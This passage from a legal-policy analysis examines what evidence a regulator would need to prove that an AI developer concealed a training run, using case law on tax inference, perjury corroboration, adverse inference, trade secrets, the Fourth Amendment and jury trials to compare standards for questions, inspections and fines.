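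Compute accounting has the same structure, with chip-hours instead of dollars. The Court warned that the tax method could lead to innocent people being convicted, and set conditions for its use. The government had to establish the couple's opening wealth with reasonable certainty, show a likely source of taxable income, and follow up reasonable explanations they offered, such as old savings. It did not have to rule out every explanation they had not mentioned. It still had to prove the case as a whole beyond a reasonable doubt.

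For a developer with a gap of 5.0 million chip-hours, the regulator would first need a reliable count of the chips. It would then need some sign of an actual run, such as a budget or an undeclared new model. It would also have to check the developer's explanations, for example by asking the maintenance team about hardware failures.

Even then, a gap in chip-hours is weaker evidence than the couple's unexplained money in *Holland*. If their wealth grew by $10,000 more than they could explain, they must have received that $10,000 from somewhere. Unexplained chip-hours may have produced nothing, because the chips may have been idle. Power records showing that the chips were busy would make the evidence much more like that in *Holland*.

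European competition law leads to a similar result. According to headnotes on Lexploria, the Commission may infer an illegal agreement from coincidences and other indirect signs if there is no other plausible explanation. Under *JFE Engineering*, a plausible alternative can defeat a case that rests only on a company's conduct. When the Commission has documents, the company must also show that they are insufficient. A developer's claim that its chips were idle might therefore be enough to answer an accounting gap, but not a manager's email about the run.

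### From two witnesses to one false statement

Perjury is the best-known crime with a corroboration rule. Under the old two-witness rule, a court could not use one witness's word alone to convict someone of lying under oath, and needed a second witness or other independent evidence. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Weiler v. United States* (1945), partly to protect honest witnesses from accusations by people who resented their testimony.

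The rule had an important exception for documents. In *United States v. Wood* (1840), an importer had sworn to a false price for his goods in order to pay less duty. The Court allowed a conviction based on papers from the family business, namely his letters to his father and his father's invoice book, without a living witness to the lie. Scheduler logs could play a similar role in a case about the disclosure of a training run.

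Congress later narrowed the two-witness rule. A 1970 statute on false testimony in federal courts requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but no particular number of witnesses or type of evidence. Courts also do not apply the rule to false statements to federal agencies. If a developer had lied in the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, a prosecutor could in principle have relied on one engineer's testimony, though a jury would probably have wanted the log as well.

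The historical reason for the rule applies to an engineer with a grudge and no documents, but not to a log that the regulator can authenticate. It also does not require the second source to be a cloud provider or chip supplier.

### What a court can infer from missing records

When the record that would settle a dispute no longer exists, a court may draw an adverse inference. This means it assumes the record would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept it.

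American federal courts restrict this inference for electronic records. If a party carelessly lost data that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, the judge may order only what is needed to repair the harm. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the data was unfavourable only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, long before anyone suspects it, may therefore face no inference. That is another reason for a disclosure law to include its own duty to keep logs.

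Even the cause of lost evidence can be hard to establish. Cen and colleagues describe a dispute in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other newspapers brought against OpenAI. The newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data, on machines the company provided, when the search results on one machine disappeared. The *Times* blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machines.

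The presumption of innocence also sets a limit when the penalty amounts to a punishment. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights allowed legal presumptions against a defendant within reasonable limits, as long as the defence could answer them. In *Murray v. United Kingdom* (1996), it allowed judges to draw conclusions from a suspect's silence when the evidence clearly called for an explanation, but not to convict mainly because of the silence.

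A regulator could therefore use a missing log to settle one uncertain number in an otherwise proven case. Suppose the regulator has the bill for 4,000 chips, and internal emails show that they all trained one model, but the developer destroyed the utilisation data after being asked for it. The regulator could reasonably assume 60 per cent utilisation, which gives 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Inferring the whole run from the missing data alone would come close to punishing the developer for silence.

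### Trade secrets and the circular problem of access

Cen and colleagues call a common problem in lawsuits over AI the "privatization of proof". A company controls the decisive evidence and demands that the other side justify its request for access, but the other side needs the evidence to justify the request. Judges often accept this demand. Defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, in 24 American proceedings, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

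Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges:

1. The judge asks whether the party seeking access lacks the evidence to prove its claim, and whether it could prove the claim with the access that the company has. If either answer is no, the request fails.
2. The judge compares the request with the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as good:

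   benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

3. The company can propose something less sensitive that would serve the same purpose. It can even accept an adverse inference instead of granting access.

In a case about training compute, the minimum evidence might be the number of chips, their hours and their average utilisation. A judge should refuse a request for the model's parameters, which would add little and expose the developer's most valuable secret, but might allow one for a sample of detailed logs. The ratio is less exact than it looks, because the judge would have to guess both the value of the evidence and the chance of a leak.

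The test is for private lawsuits. The Commission can already demand a developer's records without meeting it, and business secrecy usually affects who may see a document rather than whether the Commission may have it. If a developer could also accept an adverse inference instead of handing over its records, it might prefer a fine to revealing what it had trained, and the regulator would still know nothing about the model's risks.

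Suppliers also have secrets, such as prices, customer lists and the failure rates of their chips. A regulator can usually let them black out the prices and leave the quantities and dates visible. An estimate made with a provider's secret software is harder to handle, since the FST case shows that an unexamined program can have hidden problems. If the provider will not let the developer's experts test the software, the regulator can still use the estimate to decide what to investigate, but should not base a fine on it.

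### Privacy and free speech in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) concludes that the amendment probably does not cover billing data and usage logs in reports from cloud providers, because customers reveal this information to the provider in the ordinary course of business. The Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

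Encrypted training data is different because, in Lu's view, customers who encrypt their files and keep the key can reasonably expect privacy, although courts have not settled the question for cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services that prevent even their own staff from reading a customer's data.

A law could also turn the provider into an agent of the government. Most of the relevant cases concern images of child abuse. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court treated Google's scanning as a private search because the law required Google to report such images but not to look for them. If Congress ordered cloud providers to inspect training data, the Fourth Amendment would probably apply to their searches. Appeals courts also disagree about whether officials may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it but no employee has looked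 at it. The same uncertainty would arise if a provider used software to flag suspicious training jobs.

Lu also raises free speech. The government can generally make companies disclose uncontroversial facts, such as the time and size of a training run. Its legal position is weaker if it makes a provider judge whether a customer's model could be dangerous, and weaker still if it makes the provider write software to break its own encryption.

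A compute threshold avoids most of these objections, because the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation do not reveal what the model learned. But Lu acknowledges that regulators lose useful information when they collect only what is easy to measure. They can seek the rest from the developer, with a subpoena or warrant where the law requires one.

### The right to a jury

An American regulator may also have to persuade a jury. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings, because the Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury. The ruling raised doubts about whether many other agencies can impose penalties in their own hearings.

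In June 2026 the Court ruled the other way in a dispute over fines that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on AT&T and Verizon. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls the decision a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the Court, by eight votes to one, treated the FCC's penalty orders as statements of the agency's view that did not oblige anyone to pay. The government could collect the money only after a new trial before a jury. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* stresses that the statute explicitly guaranteed this trial.

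Justice Thomas dissented. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports his objection that the ruling punished the two companies for obeying orders they had believed were binding. The majority did not decide whether the companies should get their money back.

Congress could follow the FCC's model if it created an AI regulator with power to impose penalties. A penalty for a false compute report would be more likely to need a jury than a penalty for a missing one, because it resembles the fraud claims that juries have traditionally heard. A penalty for a missing report looks more like the workplace-safety fines that the Supreme Court let an agency impose without a jury in *Atlas Roofing* (1977). The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts, so California's constitution governs jury trials under SB 53.

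A jury gives the developer an independent judge of the facts, which answers part of the case for strict proof. But it does not raise the standard of proof, which in a civil case is normally "more likely than not". Jurors may also have to decide technical questions, such as whether utilisation was 30 or 40 per cent.

### From a question to a fine

A law can require stronger evidence for more severe steps. In the United States, police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone in the street and probable cause to make an arrest, and a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. A regulator could similarly be allowed to ask a question on weak evidence, but need stronger evidence to inspect records and the strongest to impose a fine.

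The table uses the evidence in the earlier examples to compare the "firm conviction" standard with a rule that also requires support from a third party.

| Evidence | Question | Inspection | Fine on "firm conviction" | Fine if third-party support is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer remembers "about 10,000 chips" for "a month or two" | Yes | If the answer is unsatisfactory | No | No |
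| Cloud bill for 4,000 chips over 90 days | Yes | Yes, to establish utilisation | No | No |
| Gap of 5.0 million chip-hours | Yes | Yes, to check the explanations | No | No |
| Scheduler log for 10,000 chips over 60 days, matched by the developer's own copy, and a manager's email | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| The same log and email, plus a matching cloud bill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two rules differ only in the fourth row. The high standard already blocks a fine based on a vague memory, an ambiguous bill or an unexplained gap. Requiring third-party support adds protection only when the inside evidence is strong, and then it protects guilty developers as well as honest ones. The requirement might still prevent an occasional injustice, for example if an employee planted a false log in the company's files and also sent it to the regulator.

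A rule modelled on section 6201(d) would fall between the two. If a developer reasonably disputed the log and gave the regulator full access, the regulator would have to check the disputed point against other good evidence, such as a cloud bill, power data, the approved budget or another engineer's testimony. Because a cloud bill would not be required, a developer that trained on its own chips would not be immune. An honest developer could also force the regulator to investigate a forged log.

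Early questions are also useful because the answers become evidence. In competition cases, the Commission can make a company hand over existing documents and state facts, but under the Court of Justice's *Orkem* judgment (1989) it cannot make the company admit a violation. If the same limit applies under the AI Act, the AI Office could make a developer say how many chips it used in March but not whether it had hidden a run.

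The AI Act already has separate steps for requests, evaluations and fines, but it does not specify how much evidence of an undeclared run each requires. If the requirement for an inspection is too low, a regulator can search a company's files on a competitor's rumour, but if it is too high, the regulator needs the logs to justify asking for them, which is the circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe. One middle course, based on the police standard of reasonable suspicion, is for officials to write down specific facts that point to an undeclared run and limit the inspection to the chips and dates concerned. The engineer's vague account might not meet that test on its own, but it could after the developer refused to say what the 10,000 chips had been used for.
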